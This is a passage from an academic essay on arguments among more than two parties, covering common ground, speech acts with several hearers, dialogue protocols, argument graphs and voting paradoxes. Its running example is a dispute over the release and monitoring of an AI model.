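None of the three parts is the person who can demand that the subject fulfil the commitment. A record of commitments between two people doesn't need to specify this person, but a record for five parties does.

### Global and local common ground

According to *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010), when Hamblin judges an argument as a move in a dialogue, his first test is that its premises "must be accepted". With more than two parties, we have to ask who must accept them.

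Sylvan's partial answer was that a polylogue could be in good order even if some of its members spoke to one another in a language the rest did not know, because others could interpret. He required common ground between each pair that manages to communicate. Lewiński develops this into a distinction between global common ground, which all the participants share, and local common ground, which only some of them share. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, likewise defines common ground relative to "a set of people", which can be any subgroup of the participants.

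The five parties to the dispute over M form 26 groups of two or more: 10 pairs, 10 groups of three, 5 groups of four and one group of five. In general, *n* parties form 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 such groups, which is the number of subsets minus the *n* single parties and the empty set. Two parties form one group, three form four, and ten form 1,013.

A smaller group of parties may share premises that a larger group does not. Suppose all five parties accept that M refused 90 of the 100 requests from testers playing novice attackers. D, E and R also know how the other ten testers got help, which D left out of the published report. R can use those details to argue for monitoring when talking to D and E, but the argument gives K no reason to change position, because K has never seen them. R could show K the details in confidence, or ask E to vouch for them if K trusts E, much as Sylvan's participants could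 rely on an interpreter.

Keeping track of the 10 pairs is not enough. *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example that helps to explain why. Betty emails Fred to say that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men now know, but neither knows that the other does. If she had written to them jointly, her visit would have been common ground between them. On one family of theories, something is common ground between two people when both believe it, both believe that they both believe it, and so on, for a few steps or without end.

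Similarly, a fact can be common ground within every pair in a group but not within the whole group. Suppose D, E and K discuss a flaw in the tests two at a time, until every pair has talked about it in private. When all three meet, K knows that D and E are each aware of the flaw, but not whether they have told each other. K therefore can't take the flaw for granted in front of both of them, as K could with either one alone.

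Most of the groups will have nothing of their own to record, so nobody has to keep 26 lists. Noting beside each statement who heard it, and with whom, would usually be enough.

### One remark and four hearers

Hearers of the same statement may differ in what they know, and the statement may also do different things to different hearers. The philosophers J. L. Austin and Searle, who founded the theory of illocutionary forces, assumed that each utterance has one main force, such as warning or promising, according to Tenchini's survey in *Doing More Than One Thing in Saying*.

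Lewiński argues against this assumption with an example from an academic conference. Over a cigarette, a philosopher, X, tells another, Y, "This was the best paper" of the conference that he has seen. X has paid Y a compliment, and that is all. Now suppose that X says the same thing in a crowded room while commenting on Y's paper. X is on a prize panel with two members of the audience, A and B. A has always called Y's paper weak, while B has defended it and X has hesitated. A colleague, C, who was rather arrogant in a discussion the day before, is also in the room. With the same few words, X now does four things:

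- He compliments Y.
- He disagrees with A.
- He concedes an argument to B.
- He ranks C's work below Y's.

Lewiński stipulates that X intends all four and wants the hearers to recognise them. X may also insult C, but Lewiński treats the insult as an effect of the remark, which could happen whether or not X intended it.

The remark changes X's obligations to both A and B. A can now ask X to defend the paper. B no longer has to persuade X, and can count on X's support against A.

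This differs from an indirect speech act, in which a speaker performs one act by means of another. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request by asking a question, and addresses both to the same person. An indirect speech act can also have more than two steps. In a conversation that Levinson analyses, a teenager tells her mother that ten dollars would be about right for pocket money, and her mother answers, "Ten dollars a week?" The mother is checking the amount, but also inviting her daughter to justify it and preparing to refuse. X's disagreement with A, by contrast, is not a means of conceding to B.

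Lewiński thinks that X disagrees with A by complimenting Y. I doubt this, because if Y had left the room, X would still have disagreed with A but could not have complimented Y. It seems simpler to say that X performs all four acts by making one assertion.

The example also differs from cases where hearers merely interpret a remark differently. Lauren says she gets annoyed when the bus is late. Marcus hears a complaint, and Niko, who borrowed her bicycle months ago, hears a request to return it. Lauren only meant to explain why she had been so quiet. The philosopher Casey Johnson (2023) defends illocutionary relativism in *Some Varieties of Illocutionary Pluralism*. On this view, as Tenchini explains it, Lauren's remark has all three forces, each relative to one person's response. Lewiński's claim is narrower because he counts only acts that the speaker intends.

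Relativism is awkward for a record of commitments, because a hearer could commit Lauren to a request she never made. If we rely on the speaker's intentions instead, speakers can be evasive about what they meant. Tenchini describes a third view, from Paolo Labinaz, that we should look at what people say next. If Niko offers to return the bicycle and Lauren tells him she was only explaining her mood, the request lapses. This seems the most workable rule for arguments. A hearer's reading goes on the record provisionally, and the speaker can then correct it.

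### One act or several?

A defender of the older theory could say that X's remark has only one primary force, to assert that Y's paper was the best he had seen. On this account, its other effects are consequences of that assertion and what the others had already said. The remark conflicts with A's claim that the paper was weak and supports B's claim that it was good. If X has seen C's paper, the remark also implies that C's paper is worse than Y's.

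Lewiński expects pragma-dialecticians to make a related reply. They could say that X is having several two-party discussions at once, like a chess master playing many opponents on separate boards, and that the remark is a single move in each. Lewiński answers that there is only one board, because what happens in one discussion "leaks" into the others. When X concedes to B, for instance, the two of them become a majority on the panel, and A is worse off.

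He is right about the leak, and it is a reason not to judge the discussions separately. But the leak doesn't show that X performed several acts, because a single assertion could also give B an ally and leave A in a minority.

Another of Lewiński's examples, which Tenchini recounts, is harder for the defender to explain. The leader of a research project asks a co-leader and a junior researcher together, "Can you do it by tomorrow?" This is a request to the co-leader, who can simply say no, but an instruction to the junior researcher, who needs an excuse to refuse. Describing the question as a single act of getting people to do something would leave out the difference that matters most to the junior researcher.

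Which act a statement counts as also affects the burden of proof. Lewiński discusses a scene invented by the philosopher Mary Kate McGowan, in which a philosophy department needs a new chair and nobody volunteers. Jane, a new assistant professor, asks whether Ralph, a long-serving instructor, is eligible. On Lewiński's reading, she is asking about the rules, proposing Ralph to her colleagues and encouraging Ralph himself. After an awkward silence, she says she was just trying to be clear about eligibility. Her colleagues can ask her to defend a proposal, but she has nothing to defend if she only asked a question. She goes on to argue that it would be good for everyone, so it is fair to treat her as having made a proposal.

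Analysts who prefer to speak of one act with several consequences can do so, provided they record the consequences for each hearer separately. I think the conference remark supports no stronger claim than this, but the question put to the two researchers does support one.

### The collateral straw man

A speaker can also go wrong by attributing a commitment to someone who hasn't made it. Someone who attacks a straw man misrepresents an opponent's position to refute it. In Lewiński's example, a student says that many chapters of a thesis are finished, and the supervisor asks why, if everything is done, the student doesn't submit it tomorrow.

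His second example, a constructed exchange loosely based on the Egyptian election debates, adds a third party. Shafiq calls for stability. Morsi wants to remove what is left of Mubarak's regime and install the Islamic order that he says the people want. Shafiq warns that continuing the revolution would turn Egypt into a second Iran. Sabahy objects that removing Mubarak's people need not lead to an Islamic republic, which he would not welcome either. Shafiq finds this bizarre because he thinks Sabahy has just said that the people crave an Islamic order. Sabahy replies that it was Morsi who said so.

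Lewiński calls this a collateral straw man. Shafiq reports fairly accurately what one of his opponents said, but he is now answering a different opponent. The supervisor, by contrast, changed what the student had said.

Lewiński grants that the two-party rules cover this fallacy. Pragma-dialectics forbids attacks on a standpoint that the other party has not put forward. Sabahy never put this one forward, so by that rule Shafiq's attack is an ordinary straw man. But Lewiński argues that a two-party account does not explain how the mistake happens or why it may succeed. Morsi and Sabahy both opposed the old regime, so listeners could easily confuse them, and anyone who checked whether an opponent of Shafiq had said the words would find that one had.

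This is a good reason to name the mistake, but not to add a rule against it. The existing rule is enough if the analyst applies it to each opponent separately. An analyst who treats Morsi and Sabahy as a single anti-regime party, for example, makes the same mistake as Shafiq. That party has said both that the people want an Islamic order and that such an order would be unwelcome, so Shafiq's complaint about inconsistency looks fair.

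Shafiq could legitimately have used Morsi's words against Sabahy by asking whether Sabahy agreed with them, or by arguing that continuing the revolution would bring Morsi to power, whatever Sabahy wanted. In the second case, Sabahy would have had to answer a prediction about Egypt, but would not first have had to disown someone else's opinion.

### One sentence in D's report

Suppose D's published report on M contains the sentence "Our tests show that M needs no tighter control." Earlier chapters of the report discuss the views of the other four parties, so D knows how the sentence bears on each of them.

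| Reader | What D does | What the reader can do next |
|---|---|---|
| E | Rejects E's view that the results settle nothing | Ask how the tests prove so much |
| R | Turns down monitoring | Ask what D would do if someone found a way around the safeguards |
| K | Denies that the safeguards are too weak | Point to the ten attackers who got help |
| U | Agrees that M needs no tighter control | Quote D against R and K |

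D could defend this statement well against one reader and badly against another, although one could call it, like X's remark, a single assertion with four consequences. Evidence that the ten attackers learned nothing useful might satisfy K, while E could still doubt that we can learn much about real attackers from 100 test requests. D doesn't need to defend agreeing with U, at least against U, but will find it harder to tighten the safeguards later without explaining why.

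If D had never heard of U, the sentence would still help U, but D would not have agreed with anyone. D was talking about what the tests show now, so if U reads the sentence as a promise never to tighten the safeguards, U has gone beyond what D said. U can ask D whether it was a promise, but should not tell others that it was until D answers.

The readers also differ in how far they can check the sentence. E and R know how the ten attackers got help, so D can discuss with them whether tighter control would have stopped it, but K can't join that discussion. D has made a claim to everyone and supported part of it with evidence that only some of them share.

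### Telling two audiences incompatible things

K now accuses D of telling R that every user of M gets the same strict safeguards while telling U that approved security researchers will get looser ones.

Krabbe ends his paper with a similar predicament. A hospital social worker comforts two seriously ill patients who are terrified of dying. She tells one to look forward to eternal bliss and offers the other Epicurus's argument that death is never present while we are. Neither conversation contains a mistake. Then the patients meet and argue about the afterlife, and when she walks in, both claim her support. Krabbe asks what she should do and leaves the question open.

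He does not think that contradicting oneself is automatically a fallacy. One purpose of argument is to expose hidden contradictions, which would be impossible if the rules kept people from ever expressing them. A rule also couldn't forbid every contradiction, because in a rich enough language no mechanical test can find them all. Someone who is found to have made two incompatible statements may just have to withdraw one.

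D has less of an excuse than the social worker, because R will use D's statement to decide about M's release. But K's charge may fail for several reasons. One is that D may never have made the second statement. U has been asking for looser safeguards, and since D and U both oppose tighter control, K may have attributed U's words to D, as Shafiq attributed other people's words to Morsi.

The two statements may also be compatible. D could have been talking to R about the version of M due for release this year and to U about a separate version planned for next year. Or D may have told U only that it was considering looser safeguards, which commits D to very little.

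Asserting something also differs from granting it for the sake of argument. Krabbe notes that in some dialogues a statement obliges the speaker to defend it, while in others it only lets the other party use it as a premise. D could grant K, for one discussion, that the ten attackers were typical, and refuse to grant it to R. This would be consistent, because such a concession is meant to hold only in the discussion where it is made. But when D makes a factual statement about who gets which safeguards, D should be ready to repeat it to anyone.

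Finally, D may have changed its mind. Withdrawing a statement is simple between two people, because the person who heard it also hears the withdrawal. But if D announces the new policy only to U, R will go on relying on the old one. D has to withdraw the statement in front of R and anyone else D knows is relying on it.

If none of these defences works, K has shown that at least one of D's two statements is false. K has not shown which one, or that M helps novices. D then has to tell R and U together which statement it stands by. If approved researchers will get looser safeguards, R can ask for monitoring again, because D's argument that monitoring would add little depended on everyone getting the same strict safeguards.

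## Dialogue protocols for three or more parties

If D has to withdraw a statement in front of everyone who relies on it, someone must turn that duty into a rule and apply it. Computer scientists write such rules precisely enough for software to follow, and a full set of them is a dialogue protocol. Software lacks tact and common sense, so the designer has to settle many points that people leave open, including what a third party may do.

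### The rules of an argument

Prakken's *Models of Persuasion Dialogue* reviews protocols for arguments in which the participants try to resolve a conflict of opinion. In his running example, Paul tells Olga that his car is safe. She asks why, and he says it has an airbag. She grants this but denies that it makes the car safe, because newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause. Paul replies that newspapers are unreliable about technology. Olga then mentions the car's high top speed, and Paul gives up his claim.

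A protocol for this argument lists the moves, the replies each one allows and what each does to the speaker's commitments. These are the common ones:

| Move | Permitted replies | Effect on the speaker's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Claim *p* | Ask why, claim the opposite, concede *p* | Adds *p* |
| Ask why *p* | Give a reason, retract *p* | None |
| Give a reason for *p* | Ask why the reason holds, concede it, give a counterargument | Adds the reason |
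| Concede *p* | None | Adds *p* |
| Retract *p* | None | Removes *p* |

The protocol also needs a rule for who moves next, which may give several participants the turn at once. The dialogue ends when nobody has a permitted move, and another rule determines the outcome, which in persuasion is a winner and a loser. As in chess, knowing the rules isn't enough for Paul to argue well.

Small changes to the rules can reverse the outcome. Prakken runs Paul and Olga's argument through a protocol by Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, in which participants may make only the moves that their own information supports. If Olga reasons only from her own beliefs and commitments, she denies Paul's first claim and they end in disagreement. If she must also treat Paul's commitments as information, she concedes at once, because his bare claim now counts as an argument for itself and her counterargument is no stronger.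 Paul then wins without mentioning the airbag. In a dispute among five parties, a rule like this might let whoever spoke first convert the other four.

### Neutral third parties

Prakken sorts participants into proponents of a topic, opponents, who need only doubt it, and neutral third parties, who are everyone else. Proponents and opponents can each have any number of members, but they are the only two sides. Lewiński objects that this keeps the two-party model by "theoretical fiat", though he grants that computational models need such simplifications to be workable.

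A dialogue can have several topics, and a participant can be neutral on one and take sides on another, so the definition is more flexible than the objection suggests. On the topic "M gives novices no serious help", D is the proponent, K and E are opponents, and R and U are neutral. On "D should release M with monitoring", R is the proponent and D, K and U are opponents.

The dialogue on the second topic can end without settling the terms of release. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the opponents win if nobody on either side is still committed to the topic. So if R gives up on monitoring, D, K and U all win, even though they still disagree with one another about those terms.

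The designer could add a topic for each proposal. Since each participant has a single set of commitments for the whole dialogue, Carla's set would then include both of her standards for the research prize. Walton and Krabbe's protocol has a move for demanding that someone resolve an inconsistency, and a similar move would let David challenge her. But Prakken's general definition does not specify how the result on one topic should affect the others. It even allows one participant to be a proponent of both a claim and its negation, and leaves particular protocols to deal with this.

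A neutral third party can also have an active role. Prakken's *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* adds such a party to the persuasion model to represent the adjudicator in a legal procedure. The participants' commitments then no longer determine the outcome, since a court can convict a suspect who maintains his innocence throughout.

### Protocols for more proposals and more speakers

A deliberation ends with a decision about what to do, so it doesn't have to start from a claim that one participant defends. Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons (2001), in *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues*, found that nobody had a model of how to conduct one. The same three researchers later presented what they describe as the first formal framework in *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue* (2007). A reader's notes on that paper, *39, The Eightfold Way of Deliberation Dialogue* (2008), list its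 eight stages as open, inform, propose, consider, revise, recommend, confirm and close. The model also separates proposed actions from goals, constraints, perspectives, facts and evaluations.

This suits the terms of release much better than persuasion does. D, R and U could each propose terms in the same dialogue, and K could propose withholding M. U could then evaluate R's terms from the perspective of people defending their own systems, without first becoming R's opponent. But the participants are supposed to reach a joint agreement, and D, R, K and U may never reach one.

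Adding participants does not by itself produce an argument among many parties. Dignum and Vreeswijk, in *Towards a Test Bed for Multi-Party Dialogues* (2003), point out that if one agent (an autonomous program) sends a message to all the others and each replies only to the sender, the result is a set of parallel two-party dialogues. They list design choices that arise only when there are more than two participants, or that become much harder in that case.

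The designer of a protocol for three or more parties must decide whether people may join or leave midway. If they may, "everyone is convinced" has no clear meaning until someone decides who still counts. The designer must also decide who speaks next, and can fix an order, appoint a chair or let everyone post at once, as in an internet newsgroup. Two-party protocols often forbid repeating an argument, to keep the dialogue from going on forever, but among several participants repetition may show that an argument has more support. The dialogue could end when all the participants are convinced, or most of them, or only those the speaker set out to persuade.

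Dignum and Vreeswijk built a simple program to try out such choices. Three agents with equal standing post to a public forum, and each acts once in each of seven rounds. In their sample dialogue, Arie asks how to repair a flat tyre. Bill tells him to buy a new one, and Claude tells him to find the leak and seal it. Arie doesn't know how to do either, so he asks again. Bill sends him to the hardware store, but Claude suggests putting the tyre in a bucket and watching for bubbles, which Arie can do.

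Arie receives two proposals and chooses between them by checking which he can carry out. Bill and Claude never criticise each other's advice. The program handles an inquiry among cooperative agents. Dignum and Vreeswijk say that extending it to disputes would be a big step, because the agents would have to cope with inconsistent information and find counterarguments. The two researchers report no measurements, so the program is useful mainly for the list of design choices behind it.

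### A verdict that changes with each new party

When arguments attack one another, a protocol needs a way to work out which of them survive. Many protocols use an argument graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow from each argument to every argument it attacks. *On the Outcomes of Multiparty Persuasion* (Bonzon and Maudet, 2011) describes a version by the computer scientist P. M. Dung. A set of arguments defends an argument *x* if, for every argument that attacks *x*, some member of the set attacks that attacker. The grounded extension is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends.

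Every graph has exactly one grounded extension. If the graph is finite, one can find it by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding whatever they defend, and repeating until there is nothing to add.

Suppose that the parties are discussing whether D should release M at all, and that they speak in this order:

- D's argument *a*: D should release M, because its safeguards stop most novice attackers.
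- K's argument *b*, which attacks *a*: the safeguards let ten of the 100 testers through, and real attackers will get help too.
- R's argument *c*, which attacks *b*: with monitoring, D could cut those attackers off before they did any harm.
- U's argument *d*, which attacks *c*: monitoring could not pick them out, because people defending their own systems send the same requests.

| Who has spoken | Grounded extension | Does *a* survive? |
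|---|---|---|
| D | {*a*} | Yes |
| D, K | {*b*} | No |
| D, K, R | {*a*, *c*} | Yes |
| D, K, R, U | {*b*, *d*} | No |

In the third row nothing attacks *c*, so we start with it. It attacks *b*, the only argument against *a*, so *c* defends *a*. In the fourth row we start with *d*, which defends *b* by attacking *c*. Nothing in the set attacks *b*, so *a* stays out of it. In a chain of this kind with *n* arguments, *a* survives exactly when *n* is odd.

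The parties' own aims don't predict whom they help. R opposes D's terms but rescues D's argument. U wants D to release M, but U's argument defeats the case for releasing it. Whoever decides when the hearing closes can also decide the verdict. D would like it to close after R has spoken, while K would like to wait for U.

A proponent of the two-party model can correctly reply that D and K could have produced the same graph between them, with D making arguments *a* and *c* and K making *b* and *d*. The graph does not record who made an argument, so the new arguments change the verdict however many parties there are. But D would be reluctant to use *c*, because it is a reason for the monitoring that D opposes, and K may not know what defenders' requests look like. R and U matter because they bring arguments that D and K would not make or do not know.

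Contrary proposals raise a different problem. Suppose the question is now the terms of release, and the proposals of D, R and U each attack the other two. With no other arguments, the grounded extension is empty, because it has no unattacked argument to start from. If someone adds an unanswered objection to D's proposal and another to U's, the extension contains both objections and R's proposal, although nobody has given a reason for monitoring. R has won by elimination, like Morsi in his supporter's argument. If K then proposes withholding M, and that proposal and R's attack each other, R's drops out again. An argument graph can therefore reproduce a false dilemma if it leaves out a possible answer.

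### Many participants on two sides

Bonzon and Maudet use argument graphs in a protocol meant for settings such as online debate platforms, where people contribute without coordinating. All their agents know the same arguments but may disagree about which ones attack which. They all care about the fate of a single argument, the issue. Agents whose own graph puts the issue in its grounded extension form the side PRO, and the rest form CON. The debate then runs as follows:

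1. A central authority puts the issue on a shared board, and CON moves first.
2. An agent can assert that some argument attacks one on the board, or deny an attack that is already there. An attack counts only if more agents have asserted it than denied it.
3. The authority accepts a move only if it changes the verdict on the issue in favour of the agent's own side. The turn then passes to the other side. No agent may make the same move twice.
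4. The debate ends when the side whose turn it is has no acceptable move.

The third rule makes the flipping compulsory, since every accepted move has to reverse the verdict.

Bonzon and Maudet prove results about the protocol and illustrate them with small examples. One example has three agents, and an invented story can stand in for it. Ida, Jonas and Pia are discussing whether they can trust a test. Some of the logs are missing, but there is a second copy. Ida thinks the second copy fills the gap but also discredits the test, because the copies differ. Jonas thinks it fills the gap without discrediting the test, though he thinks the missing logs would discredit the test if there were no second copy. Pia thinks the missing logs do discredit the test, because the second copy has the same gap.

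Ida first says that the second copy discredits the test. Jonas denies it, and with one person on each side, the attack no longer counts. Pia brings up the missing logs. Jonas answers that the second copy fills the gap, and Pia denies that. Jonas has no moves left, so the verdict is that they can't trust the test. Ida agrees with Jonas about the gap and could have broken the tie, but that would have helped the side she opposes. If all three had listed every attack they believed in and the majority had decided each one, the verdict would have been that they could trust the test.

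Here Ida's silence changed the outcome. In another example, the same five agents with the same opinions can reach either verdict, because members of the same side can undermine each other. The three agents in CON can win if one of them opens with the right attack. If another opens with a different attack, CON may later have to make a move that disables its own best argument, and then it can lose.

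Bonzon and Maudet also consider letting agents add their support to an attack that already stands. They prove that this gives a side no advantage and can make it lose the debate. They suggest it could still be useful in practice when time is short, because other agents may be impressed by an apparently large majority and turn to something else. The theorem does not cover this kind of conformity, because their agents only count votes and cannot be impressed.

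By the definition used here, these debates have many participants but only two parties. Bonzon and Maudet chose this deliberately, noting that if the agents cared about different issues, it might no longer be possible to sort them into PRO and CON. *Multiagent Dynamics of Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Dupuis de Tarlé, Bonzon and Maudet, 2022) describes a later protocol that gives arguments degrees of strength and lets agents learn new arguments from one another, but this protocol also evaluates a single issue.

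### One advocate for each answer

Real polylogues between programs need agents that defend different answers to an open question. Wardeh, Bench-Capon and Coenen built such a system, PISA (Pooling Information from Several Agents), in *Multi-Party Argument from Experience* (2009). PISA classifies new cases, such as applications for nursery places, and each possible classification has its own advocate. Each advocate searches a private collection of past cases for rules of the form "cases with these features usually receive this classification". A rule's confidence is the percentage of past cases with those features that received that classification.

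An advocate can propose a rule for its own answer or attack another advocate's rule, for example by adding a feature of the new case and showing that the rule's confidence then drops. An advocate can also object that a rule predicts something untrue of the case, or repair a rule after an objection. A chairperson, who defends no answer, runs the debate in rounds. In each round, every advocate may make one move or stay silent, and the chairperson accepts a move only if it changes the standing of some argument. The debate normally ends after two silent rounds, and the advocate with the strongest undefeated rule wins, though there can be a tie.

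Wardeh and her colleagues tried this on records from nursery schools in Ljubljana, which in the 1980s often had two applications for every place. The correct answer in their sample case was "highly recommended", a rating that only 328 of the 12,960 applications received. The percentages in the table are the confidence of each new rule.

| Round | "Highly recommended" | "Priority" | "Not recommended" | "Special priority" |
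|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New rule, 52.38% | | | |
| 2 | | New rule, 55.72% | New rule, 55.55% | Attacks "highly recommended" |
| 3 | New rule, 85.71% | New rule, 61.16% | Attacks "priority" | Attacks "priority" |
| 4 | | New rule, 86.95% | Attacks "priority" | |
| 5 | | | Attacks "priority" | |
| 6 | | New rule, 65.95% | | |
| 7 | Attacks "priority" | | | |

By round four, the advocate of "priority" had a rule slightly stronger than the best one for "highly recommended". The advocate of "not recommended" then pointed out that the child's family had no social problems, and adding this feature to the rule lowered its confidence to 20 per cent. The advocate of "priority" tried once more, but its rival answered, and the round-three rule for "highly recommended" remained undefeated. So "highly recommended" won partly with help from an advocate who wanted neither of the two leading answers.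 The advocate of "special priority" never proposed a rule, but its criticism also helped.

In tests on 400 applications, 100 for each answer, PISA with four advocates was right 95.45 per cent of the time. When each answer had a group of four agents, who suggested moves to a leader, accuracy rose to 99.1 per cent. Two conventional programs that used decision trees on the pooled records scored 100 and 98.75 per cent, while three that used rules like PISA's scored between 63.15 and 72.3 per cent. On a set of welfare records in which a fifth of the cases were mislabelled, the groups scored 97.2 per cent and the better decision tree scored 93.32 per cent.

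A larger evaluation by Wardeh, Coenen and Bench-Capon, in *Multiagent Based Classification Using Argumentation From Experience*, covered 29 data sets, 19 of which had three or more possible answers. PISA had the lowest error rate on 12 of the 29 and the highest average accuracy of the methods tested, at 93.6 per cent. In a test based on an invented housing benefit, its accuracy fell only from 98.47 per cent with clean records to 93.75 per cent when half of the training records had the wrong answer.

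Larger groups helped only if there were enough records to divide among the agents. On some of the smaller data sets, using four or five agents per answer raised the error rate, because each agent had too few records to find good rules. Groups of five also took nearly three times as long as single advocates.

These results do not show that extra parties improve a debate. The agents in a group all defend the same answer, so they are members of one party, and the data set fixes the number of answers in advance. Testing the effect of extra parties would require removing an advocate of a wrong answer and checking whether the others did worse without its criticism. The nursery debate suggests they might, but it is only one example.

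In the simplest form of PISA, advocates keep the answers they were given, so conformity has little chance to develop. Wardeh and colleagues describe a more advanced version in which agents can change their answer and leave their group, but their experiments do not test it. They did test two variations that come closer to conformity. In the first, for answers with a natural order, advocates stop attacking neighbouring answers that meet the ordinary threshold. This lowered the error rate on five of seven data sets. In the second, advocates of rare answers form a temporary coalition against the advocate of a common one. The error rate fell on 12 of 13 data sets when the coalition broke up after its target had been silent for two rounds, and on 11 when the target also had to leave the debate. Agreeing not to attack someone did more good than harm in these tests, but the advocates had nothing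 to gain from a wrong answer, whereas D and U might have something to gain by agreeing to spare each other's proposals.

R could still borrow much from PISA for the hearing on M. Someone with no position of their own could chair it, everyone could reply in every round, and the chair could turn away letters that changed nothing. But PISA can pick a winner from four answers, or 18, because every rule has a confidence on the same scale. Its designers can also check the winner against a known correct answer. D, R, K and U have no common scale for weighing missed attackers against rejected defenders, and they can't learn from past records which terms of release are right.

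## Deciding an outcome when there are more than two positions

Parties who have no common scale can still compare their proposals two at a time, but the results may not produce an overall winner. At the end of the budget debate, the left had beaten the government, which never answered the left's last objection, and the government had beaten the right, which conceded. In Lewiński and Blair, Lewiński imagines that speakers for the right then beat the left in a direct exchange. Each party would then have won once and lost once. He compares this to a chess tournament in which White beats Black, Black beats Yellow and Yellow beats White, so we know who played better in each game but not who is the best player.

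### How the pairs form a circle

If the left's budget is better than the government's, and the government's is better than the right's, then the left's should be better than the right's. But this can fail if each pair of parties compares budgets by different criteria, as Lewiński warned when he recommended shared ones.

| Budget | Pay cut for public workers | Expected strike days | Cut in the deficit |
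|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2% | 5 | €2 billion |
| Government | 5% | 10 | €4 billion |
| Right | 8% | 25 | €6 billion |

Suppose the left and the government agree that the smaller pay cut is better, so the left beats the government. The government and the right agree that the country cannot afford strikes, so the government beats the right. The right and the left agree that lenders will look only at the deficit, so the right beats the left.

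The circle appears because each pair uses a different column. It would disappear if all three parties had to use the same column, or the same weighting of the three, in every debate. A circle of this kind therefore shows that the parties have not yet agreed on what makes a budget good, not that the budgets are impossible to rank. The parties can next argue about what makes a budget good.

If they cannot agree, someone may suggest a knockout, in which two budgets meet and the winner faces the third. If the left and the government meet first, the left wins that round and then loses to the right. The left wins overall if the government and the right meet first, and the government wins overall if the right and the left meet first. The budget that sits out the first round always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the result. Counting victories doesn't produce a winner either, since each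 party has one. Lewiński leaves open whether the winner of a polylogue should have to beat one opponent or all of them. In this example, all three parties would win if one victory were enough, and none would if they had to beat both opponents.

### Cycles in voting

The Marquis de Condorcet described a similar circle in voting in the eighteenth century. Suppose that a parliament has three factions of 50 members each, who rank the budgets as follows:

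| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Government | Right |
| 2 | Government | Right | Left |
| 3 | Right | Left | Government |

The left's budget beats the government's by 100 votes to 50, because factions 1 and 3 prefer it. The government's budget beats the right's, and the right's beats the left's, both by the same margin.

The two circles look alike but have different causes. A budget wins a vote if more members prefer it, but it wins an argument if its defender can answer the objections from premises that both sides accept, which a party of one can do against a party of 100. In Condorcet's circle, every member has a consistent ranking, and the circle comes from adding the rankings together, so it can arise without anyone changing criteria or making a mistake.

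One kind of circle can also occur without the other. Faction 3 has an unusual ranking, since it likes the right's budget best but prefers the left's to the government's compromise. If the compromise were its second choice, the government's budget would beat each of the others by 100 votes to 50. The government would then clearly win the vote, even if the three debates still went in a circle and it had not answered the left.

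### The discursive dilemma

Voting can go wrong even on a single yes-or-no claim, if the claim depends on more than one premise. Suppose that D's claim about novices is acceptable only if both of these are true:

- P: the tests covered the dangerous tasks.
- Q: the safeguards hold up in real use.

R, K and E agree to settle the matter by majority vote. R and E took no side before, but further tests have helped them decide. R accepts both premises. K thinks the tests were thorough but expects real attackers to get past the safeguards. E trusts the safeguards but thinks the tests missed some dangerous tasks.

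| | P | Q | D's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| K | Yes | No | No |
| E | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the claim that follows from them. This is the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. No voting rule can meet all four of these conditions:

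1. It works for every combination of consistent opinions.
2. It counts all voters equally.
3. It decides every proposition, including denials such as "P is false", in the same way, and looks only at the votes on that proposition.
4. It always gives a complete and consistent set of answers.

The table is enough to prove this for three voters. Under conditions 2 and 3, only the number of votes matters. If two votes are enough to accept a proposition, the group accepts P and Q, but it also accepts that D's claim is false, because K and E believe so, and this is a contradiction. If two votes are not enough, the group does not accept P, so by condition 4 it must accept that P is false. Only E believes that, so one vote must be enough. But then the group also accepts D's claim on R's vote alone, and that claim requires P, which the group has already accepted is false.

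Groups still have to make decisions, so they give up one of the conditions. Two common methods give up the third. If R, K and E decide by premises, they vote on P and Q and use the results to decide D's claim. They accept the claim, although two of the three think it is false. If they decide by conclusion, they vote only on the claim and reject it. They then have trouble explaining why, because a majority disagrees with each reason for rejecting it. This matters if R has to publish reasons that D can appeal against.

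A simple model shows which mistakes each method tends to make. Suppose each voter judges each premise correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| The truth | Chance of accepting the claim, by premises | Chance of accepting the claim, by conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q are both true | 80% | 70% |
| Only one of them is true | 9% | 7% |
| Neither is true | 1% | 0.5% |

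Deciding by premises makes the group more likely to accept a claim, whether it is true or false. This is a reason to decide by conclusion if wrongly calling M harmless is much worse than wrongly delaying it. The figures are only illustrative, because R, K and E have seen many of the same tests and would probably make some of the same mistakes.

Deciding by premises also gives K a reason to vote dishonestly. K believes P, but by voting against it, K could make the group reject a conclusion K thinks is false. Voting on the conclusion removes this reason, since K can vote against it directly.

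A third method, suggested by the burden of proof, does not require the group to judge every proposition true or false. The group could treat a premise as established only if all three voters accept it. P and Q would each fall one vote short, so D would not yet have proved the claim, but the group would not have to declare either premise false. The drawback is that K alone could block any safety case.

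Discussion may make all these methods unnecessary. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that the paradox cannot arise if the voters can be lined up so that, on every proposition, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. R, K and E cannot be lined up this way, because each of them is alone on one of the three propositions and would have to stand at one of the two ends. If K convinces E that real attackers will get past the safeguards, the order R, K, E meets the condition, and the majority accepts P but rejects both Q and the claim.

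If any one of the three changed their mind about either premise, the majority's answers would be consistent. Two of the six possible changes would lead the majority to accept D's claim and the other four would lead it to reject the claim, so the discussion would still matter a great deal to D. A group in this dilemma therefore has good reason to ask K and E for their evidence before it chooses between voting methods.

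### Combining the parties' argument graphs

A similar problem arises when people evaluate arguments. *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of ten jurors who must decide together whether there is evidence against a suspect, and likens their problem to the discursive dilemma.

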